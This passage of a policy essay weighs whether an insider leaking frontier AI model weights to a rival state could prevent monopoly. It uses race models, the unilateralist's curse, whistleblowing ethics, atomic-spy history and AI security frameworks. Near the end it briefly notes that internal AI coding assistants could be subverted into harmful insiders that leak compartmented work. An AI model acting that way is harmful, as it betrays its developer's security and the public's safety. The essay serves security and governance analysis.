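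A state is dangerous when it is behind but could still win by gambling. Stafford and his colleagues compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, and states that are level can deploy the version they understand and still have a chance of winning.

Let *p* be the chance that the laggard's best version settles the race, by victory or disaster, when the laggard deploys it. If δ₁ is low, δ₀ is moderate and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough, there is a threshold τ such that:

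- if *e* × *p* is greater than τ, an uneven race is riskier than a level one;
- if *e* × *p* lies between 2δ₁ and τ, a level race is riskier;
- if *e* × *p* is 2δ₁ or less, both sides wait and there is no risk.

In one of their illustrations, a desperate laggard that draws level and switches to the safer version cuts the risk of each attempt from 11 per cent (δ₀) to 1 per cent (δ₁).

On this reasoning, a leak could make the world safer if the recipient was hostile, close behind and about to gamble, but a leak to a state that had given up would tempt it back into the race. Stafford and his colleagues are wary of other countries helping a laggard to catch up. They think it may be better to reduce the hostility, or to dissuade both sides from deploying the technology at all.

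The hopeful case doesn't fit leaked weights well. In this race model, a state catches up by learning, so by the time it draws level it also knows how to deploy the technology more safely. A state that receives leaked weights gets the capability without that understanding. If it is also short of chips, it may end up in the most dangerous position, close behind the leader with a strong reason to gamble.

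In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a leading government can sometimes trade technical knowledge for a laggard's promise not to pursue one kind of technology. When the prize for winning is high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. An insider who leaks the knowledge gets no promise in return, and may leave the gap too small for a later bargain.

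### Eight months with and without a leak

In an example from an online debate about securing AI models, a leading company or country has a model that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. At full speed, the leader could train a much better successor in four months and a superintelligent one, far beyond human ability, in another four. Its rival has a fifth of the compute and would need at least 12 months, and more likely 18, to build a model like the leader's current one. Neither side knows exactly how fast the other can go, so the leader plans for the earliest date the rival might plausibly finish.

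| | Weights leaked | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest the leader fears the rival could reach superintelligence | 5 months | 17 months (12 to match the present model, then 5) |
| Time the leader needs at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Time to spare for safety | None; 3 months short | 9 months |

Without the leak, the leader could give just over half of its effort to safety and still expect to finish first. After a leak, it could not be sure of winning even if it dropped every precaution, and it would have five months instead of 17 to negotiate with the rival and develop ways to verify an agreement.

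The five-month figure is too low, because it is the optimistic estimate for only one of the rival's two training steps. If both steps took five months, the leader would have two months to spare with the leak and 14 without it. Either way, the leader loses 12 months because of the leak, which is the least time the rival would have needed to build the model on its own. If the rival had been only three months behind, the leader would have lost three months.

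The example also counts against claim 2. On its central estimates, the rival would need 20 months for each step, or 40 in all, compared with the leader's eight. Even with the weights, it would be far from parity. The leader hurries because it can't rule out that the rival is much faster than it looks. A leak could therefore fail to create a balance and still take away time that the leader might have spent on safety.

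All this assumes that the leader discovers the leak. If it doesn't, it will act as though it still had 17 months, so its safety work will continue, but the rival may overtake it without warning. The insider leaked the model to restrain the leader, and an undetected leak can't do that.

### Whether rivals who can see each other race less

Another participant in the same debate thought that stolen models might calm a race. Two evenly matched governments might each see a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. Each would speed up to be safe, notice the other doing the same and speed up again. If they had access to each other's models, they would know they were evenly matched. On this view, it may be best if the major powers all have access to one another's AI.

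Armstrong and his colleagues had found that knowing more about rivals often increases the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. They let luck play a part, so that a team with performance *k*₁ beats a team with performance *k*₂ with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

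where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures decisiveness. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time, and if *m* is 6, about 65 per cent. As *m* grows without limit, the better team always wins, which is what Armstrong and his colleagues had assumed. In the case that Emery-Xu and his colleagues plotted, open knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous above it.

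They illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. Better information would have calmed the Americans, who raced to catch up and by 1961 had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the Sputnik satellite proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

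This is only partly encouraging for the leaker. Information calms a race when it reveals that the two sides are far apart, and a leak brings them closer together. A leak also informs only the recipient, since the leader learns nothing new about the recipient's model. Decisiveness may also be high for AI, because Emery-Xu and his colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as a successor model trained by familiar methods would be.

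Rivals could also learn about each other without handing over the weights. The leader might let the rival send questions to its best model under supervision. But the rival could not be sure that this was the best model, or that the leader had not weakened it for the test. Inspectors might solve that problem, but nobody has yet shown that they could do so without learning secrets themselves.

A different defence of leaking is that nobody will pay much for a lead that others can steal. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal any model, no company or army would gain from training one. If theft were impossible, the first to build a very powerful model might dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race would be enormous. The main evidence against this argument, which the post also gives, is that OpenAI raised 40 billion dollars when governments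 could almost certainly have stolen its models. Investors may have expected theft to be rare, or expected to earn their money back before theft mattered.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the danger comes from the prize. In its illustrative scenario, three companies racing at full speed run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe over 18 months. Removing the contest between them closes most of the gap in risk between racing and coordination. But a single leak would not remove the contest unless developers believed that every later model would leak too.

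They would more likely make sure that it didn't. Another reply in the online debate describes how this might happen. A company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it at once. The American government then locks the company down. The company's later models are secure, so a lead is worth having again, but China can now use the stolen model to speed up its own research, and the United States has to race to stay ahead. If the company had been secured earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position.

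This seems the more likely sequence after an insider's leak, because a company that found out would certainly tighten its security. It would also trust the rival less, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper from September 2026, suggests why that could matter. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI. When the hazard is moderate, they can settle into racing or into pacing themselves, and either pattern can sustain itself. If the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, a leak during talks about slowing down could be enough to start a race.

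### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

A rival may be able to prevent a monopoly without the leader's model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

The threats escalate. A state would first spy on the project. It could then secretly degrade training runs, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often, and later openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the building. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the leader could do little to protect itself. A large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

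A state with mediocre models but good hackers or missiles could still threaten an AI project years ahead of its own. If Hendrycks and his colleagues are right, an insider who fears an American monopoly can rely on the Chinese government to prevent it. China would need to know that the project exists and how far along it is, but it wouldn't need a copy of the model.

The proposal has serious weaknesses. A rival has to notice the dangerous project in time and decide that it has crossed a threshold that nobody has clearly defined. The leading power may treat sabotage as an act of war, or doubt that the rival would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks and his colleagues accept that the system needs maintenance, including agreed steps of escalation and some means of inspecting data centres.

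A leak could also upset this kind of deterrence. The paper's list of hostile acts puts the theft of weights on the same step as covert sabotage, so the leader might see the leak as an attack by the recipient, even if the insider had acted alone. The leader would then have a reason to sabotage the recipient's data centres before the recipient could use the stolen model to build a better one. American officers who favoured preventive war felt the same temptation when their nuclear monopoly was ending, but a cyberattack is much easier to order than a nuclear attack.

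### A leak to one rival and a leak to everyone

An insider who distrusts both governments might prefer to publish the weights online. The rival state would still get them, so the leading state would have the same reason to hurry. Every criminal with enough computing power could also use the model.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to estimate who would gain from a leak. Commey studies companies that publish their own models, but much of the arithmetic also applies to a public leak. If a group finds substitutes for a withheld model at a yearly rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publication helps the group only if it still has no substitute. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders, such as the people who maintain ordinary software.

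After one year, about 39 per cent of the sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have the model only because it was published. The same would be true of nearly all small-time criminals, who have hardly any other way to get one. The rates are assumptions, but the order of the three groups is plausible. A public leak helps small-time criminals most, though nobody meant to help them, and it helps the powerful state that the insider wants to strengthen least.

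The best argument for leaking to everyone is that defenders, such as hospitals and software maintainers, would get the model too. A secret leak to one government gives them nothing. But a sudden public leak gives the model to attackers and defenders on the same day. A company that publishes its own model can first give selected defenders access, so that they might repair their systems before attackers get it.

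Repairs are slow where failure would do the most harm. Hendrycks and his colleagues point out that power grids and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws because operators can't shut them down to fix it. Biological threats are even harder to counter, since designing a cure takes much longer than spreading a disease. They therefore want to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and small hostile states, even while the great powers restrain one another.

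A government that received the model in secret would have its own reasons to keep it from criminals. But it would have to give its engineers access, and any of them could leak the model again. An insider who chooses a single recipient therefore cannot be sure that no one else will get the model.

### When a leak would help and when it would harm

The leaker has the better case if the American government is about to use an unreleased model to dominate other countries and no rival can credibly threaten to stop it. The recipient must have enough compute to use the model before the next one makes it obsolete, and enough skill to run it safely. The case is also stronger if the recipient was close behind and already preparing to gamble. The American government must also learn of the leak and respond by negotiating, although it could instead tighten security at its laboratories and speed up development.

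The critics are right if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because the months of lead time the leader can spare are then worth more than having a second owner. They are also right if the recipient is short of chips, since the leak would frighten the leader without giving the recipient the means to restrain the leader. If the leaked model is already on public sale, neither side has much at stake, because a Chinese laboratory could expect to match it within months.

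The conditions under which the critics would be right look more common. Compute is hard to move, a company that discovers a leak will tighten its security, and a front-runner with no time to spare has little reason to be careful. The leaker's case depends on an unusual combination of circumstances, and an employee could observe only some of them. An employee at an American laboratory might see evidence of what the government planned to do with a model, but would have to guess how many chips the recipient had and whether its leaders were about to gamble.

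## Whether one insider should decide for everyone

An employee who knows so little about the recipient can easily misjudge what a leak would do. Colleagues with the same access can misjudge it too, and a leak happens if even one of them acts. The leaker's fifth claim, that one person may decide, therefore depends partly on how much to trust a judgement that colleagues do not share. It also depends on authority, because someone with good judgement may still have no right to decide for everyone else.

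### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone and none can stop the others. If they all follow their own judgement, the action happens whenever the most optimistic of them favours it.

Suppose a leak would in truth do harm, and give it a value of −1. Each insider's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Insiders favour leaking if their estimate is above zero, so they have to err by more than one standard deviation in the leak's favour. The probability of that, *p*, is about 0.16. If *N* insiders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them wrongly favours the leak is

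1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Number of insiders | Chance that at least one wrongly favours leaking | Chance that a majority does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.97 | Less than 0.001 |

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. The average of the estimates is close to the truth and tends to get closer as the group grows, but the person with the highest estimate decides, and that estimate tends to get further from the truth. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

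Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Rotblat, who later resigned from Los Alamos, had made a similar decision in 1939. He realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the danger.

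### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the insiders make errors independently. If all 20 rely on the same mistaken report about the rival, they will all make the same error, and the chance of a harmful leak will stay at 0.16. Colleagues who talk to one another and read the same news fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

The calculation also assumes that every insider could carry out the leak and knows as much as the others. In a project that divides up its secrets, *N* is the number of people who could take something useful, and they may be a small fraction of the staff.

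Many insiders who favour a leak will be too afraid of prison to go through with it. If only one in ten would dare, the chance of a harmful leak among 20 insiders falls from 97 per cent to about 27 per cent, but with 200 insiders it is 96 per cent. Those who are willing to risk prison may also be the most certain people rather than the best judges.

Two further assumptions fit the atomic spies badly. One is that everyone wants the common good and errs only at random, whereas Fuchs's trust in Soviet policy biased his judgement. The other is that a second leak adds nothing to the first, but Moscow valued Hall's report partly because it matched Fuchs's.

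### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They can do this by sharing their information and debating the decision, by adjusting their own estimates to account for the curse, or by leaving the decision to the group whatever they privately believe.

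To allow for the curse, an insider should imagine being the only one who favours the leak. In the model, the insider's decision matters only in this case, because otherwise somebody else would leak anyway. The insider then has to ask why everyone else, with equally good information, came to the opposite view. In a version of the model where leaks are as likely to be good as bad, an insider should leak only if they estimate its value at above 0.54 when two people could leak, or above 1 when four could. If all four insiders use the higher threshold, the chance of the harmful leak falls from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A leak with a true value of +1 would still happen about 94 per cent of the time, because only one of the four has to reach the threshold.

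This reasoning is hard to apply consistently. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that if everybody stays silent out of caution, their silence reveals nothing about what they think, and each person must again rely on private judgement. One solution is for people who favour acting to do so only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 people each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly, and each person who favours acting should do so with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, a harmful act would then have about a 43 per cent chance of happening, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their first impression. A majority vote would approve it only about 2 per cent of the time.

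Voting works much better, but it requires people to talk. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines. An insider can't hold such a meeting about giving secrets to a foreign government. Hall only hinted to his roommate Glauber at what he had done, and Glauber moved out. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone who can't hold a vote should imagine how it would go, but they recognise that people may overestimate how many others agree with them.

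A vote also corrects only the errors that people do not share. Employers choose staff for secret work partly for their loyalty, so insiders may be too reluctant to leak. Suppose a leak would do good, with a value of +1, but loyalty lowers every insider's estimate by 1.5. A majority of five insiders would then approve the leak only 17 per cent of the time, but at least one would favour it 84 per cent of the time. In this case, a lone leaker would be correcting the group's mistake. In a laboratory where most of the staff distrusted their employer, insiders might instead be too willing to leak.

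It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among people able to leak the bomb's secrets would have left out nearly everyone who had to live with the result, including scientists who had refused to work on the bomb or, like Rotblat, had quit. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but do not settle it.

### Whether history favours conformity

Daniel Ellsberg gave the press the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with the same clearance presumably thought he should not leak them. If he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet, and many people now think that would have been a loss. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have made history go better overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical post, takes this as an admission that the historical record does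 not support them.

They reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the rest. A wider electorate might also have supported Ellsberg. They claim only a *prima facie* case for conformity, which other reasons can outweigh. Where people are already too afraid to act alone, more conformity would make things worse.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a better way to tell the cases apart. He argues that institutions often catch the errors of overconfident individuals. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on for development despite signs of side effects, because later trials are meant to detect them. The curse is most dangerous where there are no such checks. Armstrong thinks this is likely with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he counts future AI as all three.

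Editors, judges and voters could examine the documents Ellsberg leaked and decide what to do about them, but only people working for the Soviet government could examine the report Hall gave to Kurnakov.

### The owner also decides alone

A defender of the lone leaker can answer that if the insider doesn't decide, the technology's owner will, without a fair vote. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to keep the bomb secret, although the decision affected people everywhere. The leaders of an AI company could decide just as privately what to do with an unreleased model. Both owners benefit from the monopoly, so neither is a neutral judge of whether it is dangerous. If it is wrong for an insider to impose parity on the world without asking, it seems equally wrong for the owner to impose a monopoly.

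The theory of the curse gives this answer some support. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem also works in reverse, so that when any one party can block something, good things happen too rarely. An owner who refuses to share has this power.

One reply appeals to democracy. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) argues that the duty to respect a state's secrets is strong in a democracy, because its citizens have collectively decided who holds which powers, and that no such duty exists under a tyranny. But an American monopoly would mainly threaten foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, and nobody elects the head of an AI company. Democracy therefore gives the technology's owner some authority over the country's own citizens but much less over the rest of the world.

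A better reply is that a leak can't be undone, while an owner who keeps a technology secret can still decide to share it later. The United States kept the bomb secret in 1944 but could still offer international control in 1946. Hall came to believe that he had been wrong about the Soviet state, but by then he could not take the design back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

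Secrecy makes an irreversible decision harder to correct, because people who might have shown the leaker to be wrong do not know there is anything to argue about. Voters can remove a president they know has handled a monopoly badly, but they cannot hold an unknown leaker to account.

This reply no longer works when the owner is about to do something irreversible. If a government were preparing an unprovoked attack with its new weapon, waiting would not preserve any options for the victims. An insider with clear evidence of such a plan would have a much better claim to act alone than one who feared what some future government might do. Even then, warning the victims or the press might be enough, and the insider would have to explain why handing over the weapon was necessary.

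### Conditions for breaking secrecy

Delmas sets three main conditions for when a whistleblower may break the law to reveal a secret. The secret should concern serious government wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The whistleblower should try lawful means first, unless they would be useless, and should take care to limit the harm, for example by editing the documents and choosing who receives them.

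Aftergood's (2014) review of Rahul Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* lists five conditions that Sagar thinks a leak must meet. It must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, be as limited as possible, and be made publicly. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics* adds that Sagar wants leakers to use "the least drastic means" and to give their names, so that the public can examine their motives.

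Nearly all of these conditions are hard to meet with a leak meant to create parity. Owning a powerful technology is not in itself an abuse of authority. An insider can black out names in a document but can't redact model weights, because a rival needs the complete file to use them. The public learns nothing from a secret transfer to another government.

Civil disobedience has similar requirements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the most widely accepted account defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. People who practise it accept the legal consequences. Aftergood quotes an American judge, T.S. Ellis III, who applied this idea to leaks in 2009, saying that a leaker must "stand up and say, 'I did it. Give me the consequences'".

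It may be too much to ask insiders to act openly. Delmas accepts anonymous whistleblowing because the penalties can be so severe, and Sagar accepts it when it exposes gross wrongdoing. Some philosophers count Edward Snowden, who secretly copied files on American mass surveillance, as a civil disobedient because he later took responsibility. But even an anonymous whistleblower gives the information to the public, while an insider who secretly gives a rival the technology also hides the fact that it was shared.

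An insider who fails these tests was not necessarily wrong. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, limits the problem of civil disobedience to citizens who accept the constitution of a more or less just democracy. Delmas distinguishes whistleblowers, who challenge how a state uses its power, from spies, who undermine what it needs to protect itself. She notes that the legal scholar Youngjae Lee thinks even espionage can sometimes be justified. But the justification would have to account for what the recipient is likely to do with the secret, which the insider may be poorly placed to judge.

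Hall met few of these conditions in October 1944. He feared what the Western allies might do but had no evidence of an abuse. He is not known to have tried any lawful means, although older and better-connected scientists who did try got nowhere. He set no limits on what Moscow could do with his report and offered to supply more. His only known adviser was Sax, who shared his sympathies and did not work on the bomb. Even in the 1990s he did not admit to a specific act. He had a good excuse for not going public, because a wartime announcement would have informed Germany as well as the Soviet Union. But this excuse covers only telling an ally that the bomb existed, not giving it the implosion design or keeping up his Soviet contacts for years after Germany surrendered.

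## What AI developers can do about insiders who fear a monopoly

An AI developer cannot count on every employee to apply such moral tests before copying a file. It can make leaking harder and give its staff fewer reasons to leak, but some security measures may also make staff more afraid of what their employer or government intends.

### Why ordinary checks miss a leaker of conscience

Employers who worry about theft usually look for debts, greed or a criminal past. Gekker and colleagues report that commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and previous jobs. American security clearances also cover finances, foreign contacts, drug use and social media. But they might still find nothing against an employee who pays the bills, has no foreign ties and believes that no country should own a technology alone. The FBI missed Hall and Greenglass even though it checked the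 Manhattan Project's staff for criminal records and links to rival governments, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

Stricter political checks might have caught more of the atomic spies, since Hall, Fuchs and May all had communist pasts. But the wartime project needed physicists too badly to be selective. AI developers have no equivalent of party membership to check for, and worry about concentrated power is too common in the industry to be a useful warning sign. Suppose a check flags 90 per cent of future leakers and 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 1,000 employees, one of them a future leaker, it would flag about 50 innocent people, and each person flagged would have less than a one in fifty chance of being the leaker.

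### How the risk grows with access

Soviet spies reportedly made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's staff, or fewer than 130 of the nearly 129,000 people employed at its peak. The share was probably higher among scientists with valuable secrets, because most of the staff knew nothing worth stealing and a disproportionate number of the known spies held senior posts. However, Soviet communism attracted educated people all over the world, and no rival of the United States has that appeal today.

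The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of leaking over some period, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the formula behind the unilateralist's curse.

| People with access | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.0001 | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
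| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% |

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages. When the risk is small, it is roughly *n* times *p*, so halving the number of people with access helps about as much as halving each person's chance of trying to leak. If monitoring stops nine attempts in ten, a workforce with a *p* of 0.001 is no more dangerous than an unmonitored one with a *p* of 0.0001.

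The assumption that people decide independently whether to leak is optimistic. A government takeover, or news of a planned attack, could make everyone more willing to leak on the same day. If each person's chance of leaking, *p*, rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 in a group of 1,000, the risk of at least one leak would rise from 10 to 63 per cent, even if the company gave no one new access.

### What security can do now

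*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security. Most current work on the problem builds on it. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders who act with their own resources. Level 5 might stop most of the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND said in a newsletter that companies could start at once by cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to test their defences.

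An insider who wants to arm a rival state may not remain a level 3 threat for long. Hall found his first Soviet contact himself, but Soviet intelligence later sent him an experienced courier. Once a foreign intelligence service is helping, the company faces that service's skills as well as the employee's access.

Dividing duties makes it harder for anyone to act alone. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data. A company can apply the same rule to copying model weights without much disruption. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most work in the laboratories would not require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights.

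Know-how is much harder to protect because employees carry it in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to the techniques behind the models. Its main safeguard is compartments, which limit each person to part of the work. At level 2, developers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments and monitoring for unusual behaviour, and level 4 adds reporting of personal relationships and limits on foreign travel. At level 5, staff with government-style clearance would work only at approved sites, which might include living quarters.

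An internal AI coding assistant with broad access may reveal one compartment's work to someone in another, so more people may be able to reach a secret than are on the access list. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, expect companies to need protection from AI systems themselves, which can act as harmful insiders if an outsider subverts them.

Developers are well short of the higher levels. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its current security standard was not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", and that defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes this admission and gives employees who work with a state's intelligence service as an example. Hall fit that description after his first few meetings. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee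 and Aarne, 2026) describes the industry's adoption of RAND's 2024 framework as incomplete, and Gekker and colleagues estimate that reaching level 5 would take five years or more.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators roughly how many people have each kind of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Regulators could then at least use a realistic value of *n* in the formula. The companies would submit these figures confidentially, because a description of the defences could help a thief.

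### What security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who mostly agreed that strong protection is expensive and that nothing less would stop a determined state. The experts disagreed about whether it was worth the lost productivity and collaboration. Part of that loss may fall on the most careful companies, because rivals with looser vetting can hire the people those companies reject or drive away. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Nevo replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly with frontier models. That answers much of the objection for model weights, but less of it for know-how, which far more people have.

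Suspicion can also drive away someone who would have stayed. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, worked on American rockets during the Second World War. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and in 1955 the United States deported him to China without having proved that he was a spy. He went on to build missile systems for the Chinese government. By deporting him, officials gave China the knowledge they had feared he would pass on, including tacit knowledge that stolen documents could not have conveyed. His case shows that excluding the wrong person can do as much harm as trusting the wrong one, though one case does not show that vetting usually backfires.

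Chinese researchers are again under suspicion. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, includes the many Chinese nationals at American laboratories in its account of the insider threat, because the Chinese government is known to pressure people through family and money. That pressure is a real danger, and an employee who gives in to it may not want a balance of power. But nationality is a poor guide to who fears an American monopoly. Hall, who feared one, was born in New York. By some measures nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, so a company that treated them all as suspects would lose a lot of talent and give loyal employees a grievance.

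Secrecy can also hide safety problems. A researcher confined to one compartment may never learn of a fault that another team has found, and outside experts cannot examine a model they have not heard of. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. If developers keep their most dangerous systems internal for longer, fewer people will be able to notice the systems' faults.

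Such restrictions tend to remain after the reasons for them are gone. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in his 2021 book on American nuclear secrecy, warns other scientific fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". He accepts that secrecy may make sense for information that others are unlikely to discover, that could do much more harm than good, and that its owner can control. A company can control model weights more easily than ideas about training, because it can keep the weights on a few guarded machines. But it is unclear whether either is unlikely to be discovered by others, since competitors often reach similar results within months.

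### Removing the reason to leak

Security measures don't change an insider's reasons for leaking. A developer could also try to make the argument for leaking less convincing, particularly the claims that a monopoly is dangerous and that no lawful way of preventing it would work.

Binding limits on how a company or government uses its lead would address the fear of monopoly most directly. A company might promise in a contract, or a government by treaty or statute, not to use an advanced model for certain kinds of attack or coercion. Outsiders would need a way to check that the owner was keeping the promise. Sharing the benefits could also help. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons, and an AI developer could likewise let other countries use a model under supervision without giving them the weights. Iran and Libya accepted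 the nuclear bargain and still bought from Khan, so shared benefits will not satisfy a government that wants the weapon itself, but they might persuade an employee that the rest of the world is not at the owner's mercy.

Protected reporting channels would give a worried employee somewhere to go before considering a foreign government. They also help to catch spies, because colleagues are often the first line of monitoring a company has. This works only if employees can safely report what they notice. Veerman, who warned FDO about Khan, later lost his job.

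Being open with staff about government and military work is riskier. If a company tells staff beforehand what it has agreed to, those who object can leave before they learn more secrets, and the rest need not rely on rumours. But Groves was also being open when he reportedly told Rotblat that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If the company sets no limits on how its technology is used, openness may give an insider who fears a monopoly the evidence they lacked.

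### What laws and laboratories offer

The main laws on frontier AI focus more on accidents and misuse than on domination by the AI's owner. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models used internally. Delaney and colleagues note that developers must follow the plans they publish, but that neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice commit to guarding against insider threats.

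SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This helps employees who think a model is unsafe, but it offers little to those who fear how the federal government will use a safe one, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. An employee who shared Hall's later worry would be reporting to the kind of authority that worried Hall.

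The laboratories' promises address the fear of monopoly more directly but are easier to withdraw. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of advanced AI that "unduly concentrate power". In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, though it noted that the constitution does not cover some specialised models. Each company can rewrite its own promise, and neither promise binds a government that takes control of the model.

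OpenAI's record on internal dissent is mixed. Until 2024 it asked departing employees to sign agreements that could take away their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists exposed them, and later published its policy on raising concerns. It let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But ABC News reported that after the dismissals of October 2026, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

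There is little evidence that such measures reduce leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place whistleblower protection at level 2, among the basic, inexpensive measures, but they base their levels largely on experts' judgement rather than counts of leaks prevented. A company's lack of known leaks is also weak evidence, since successful leaks may stay secret.

If May told the truth about why he stopped spying, official openness and the prospect of international control helped to end one leak. According to the Manhattan Project's official history, summarised in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), staff kept secrets largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the fighting men. The project usually responded to breaches with a reprimand and a warning. But shared values protected the bomb better from Germany than from the Soviet Union, an ally whose soldiers were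 also fighting. Fuchs wanted the Soviet side to win and Ding wanted a business, so no promise about how a lead would be used would have dissuaded either of them.

### Aschenbrenner's case for lockdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for much tighter secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had dismissed him that year over an alleged leak; he says he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. He argued that a rival who stole a model capable of automating AI research could start building its successors immediately, and that the American lead would disappear when developers most needed time for safety. He thought stolen training methods could help China as much as ten times more compute.

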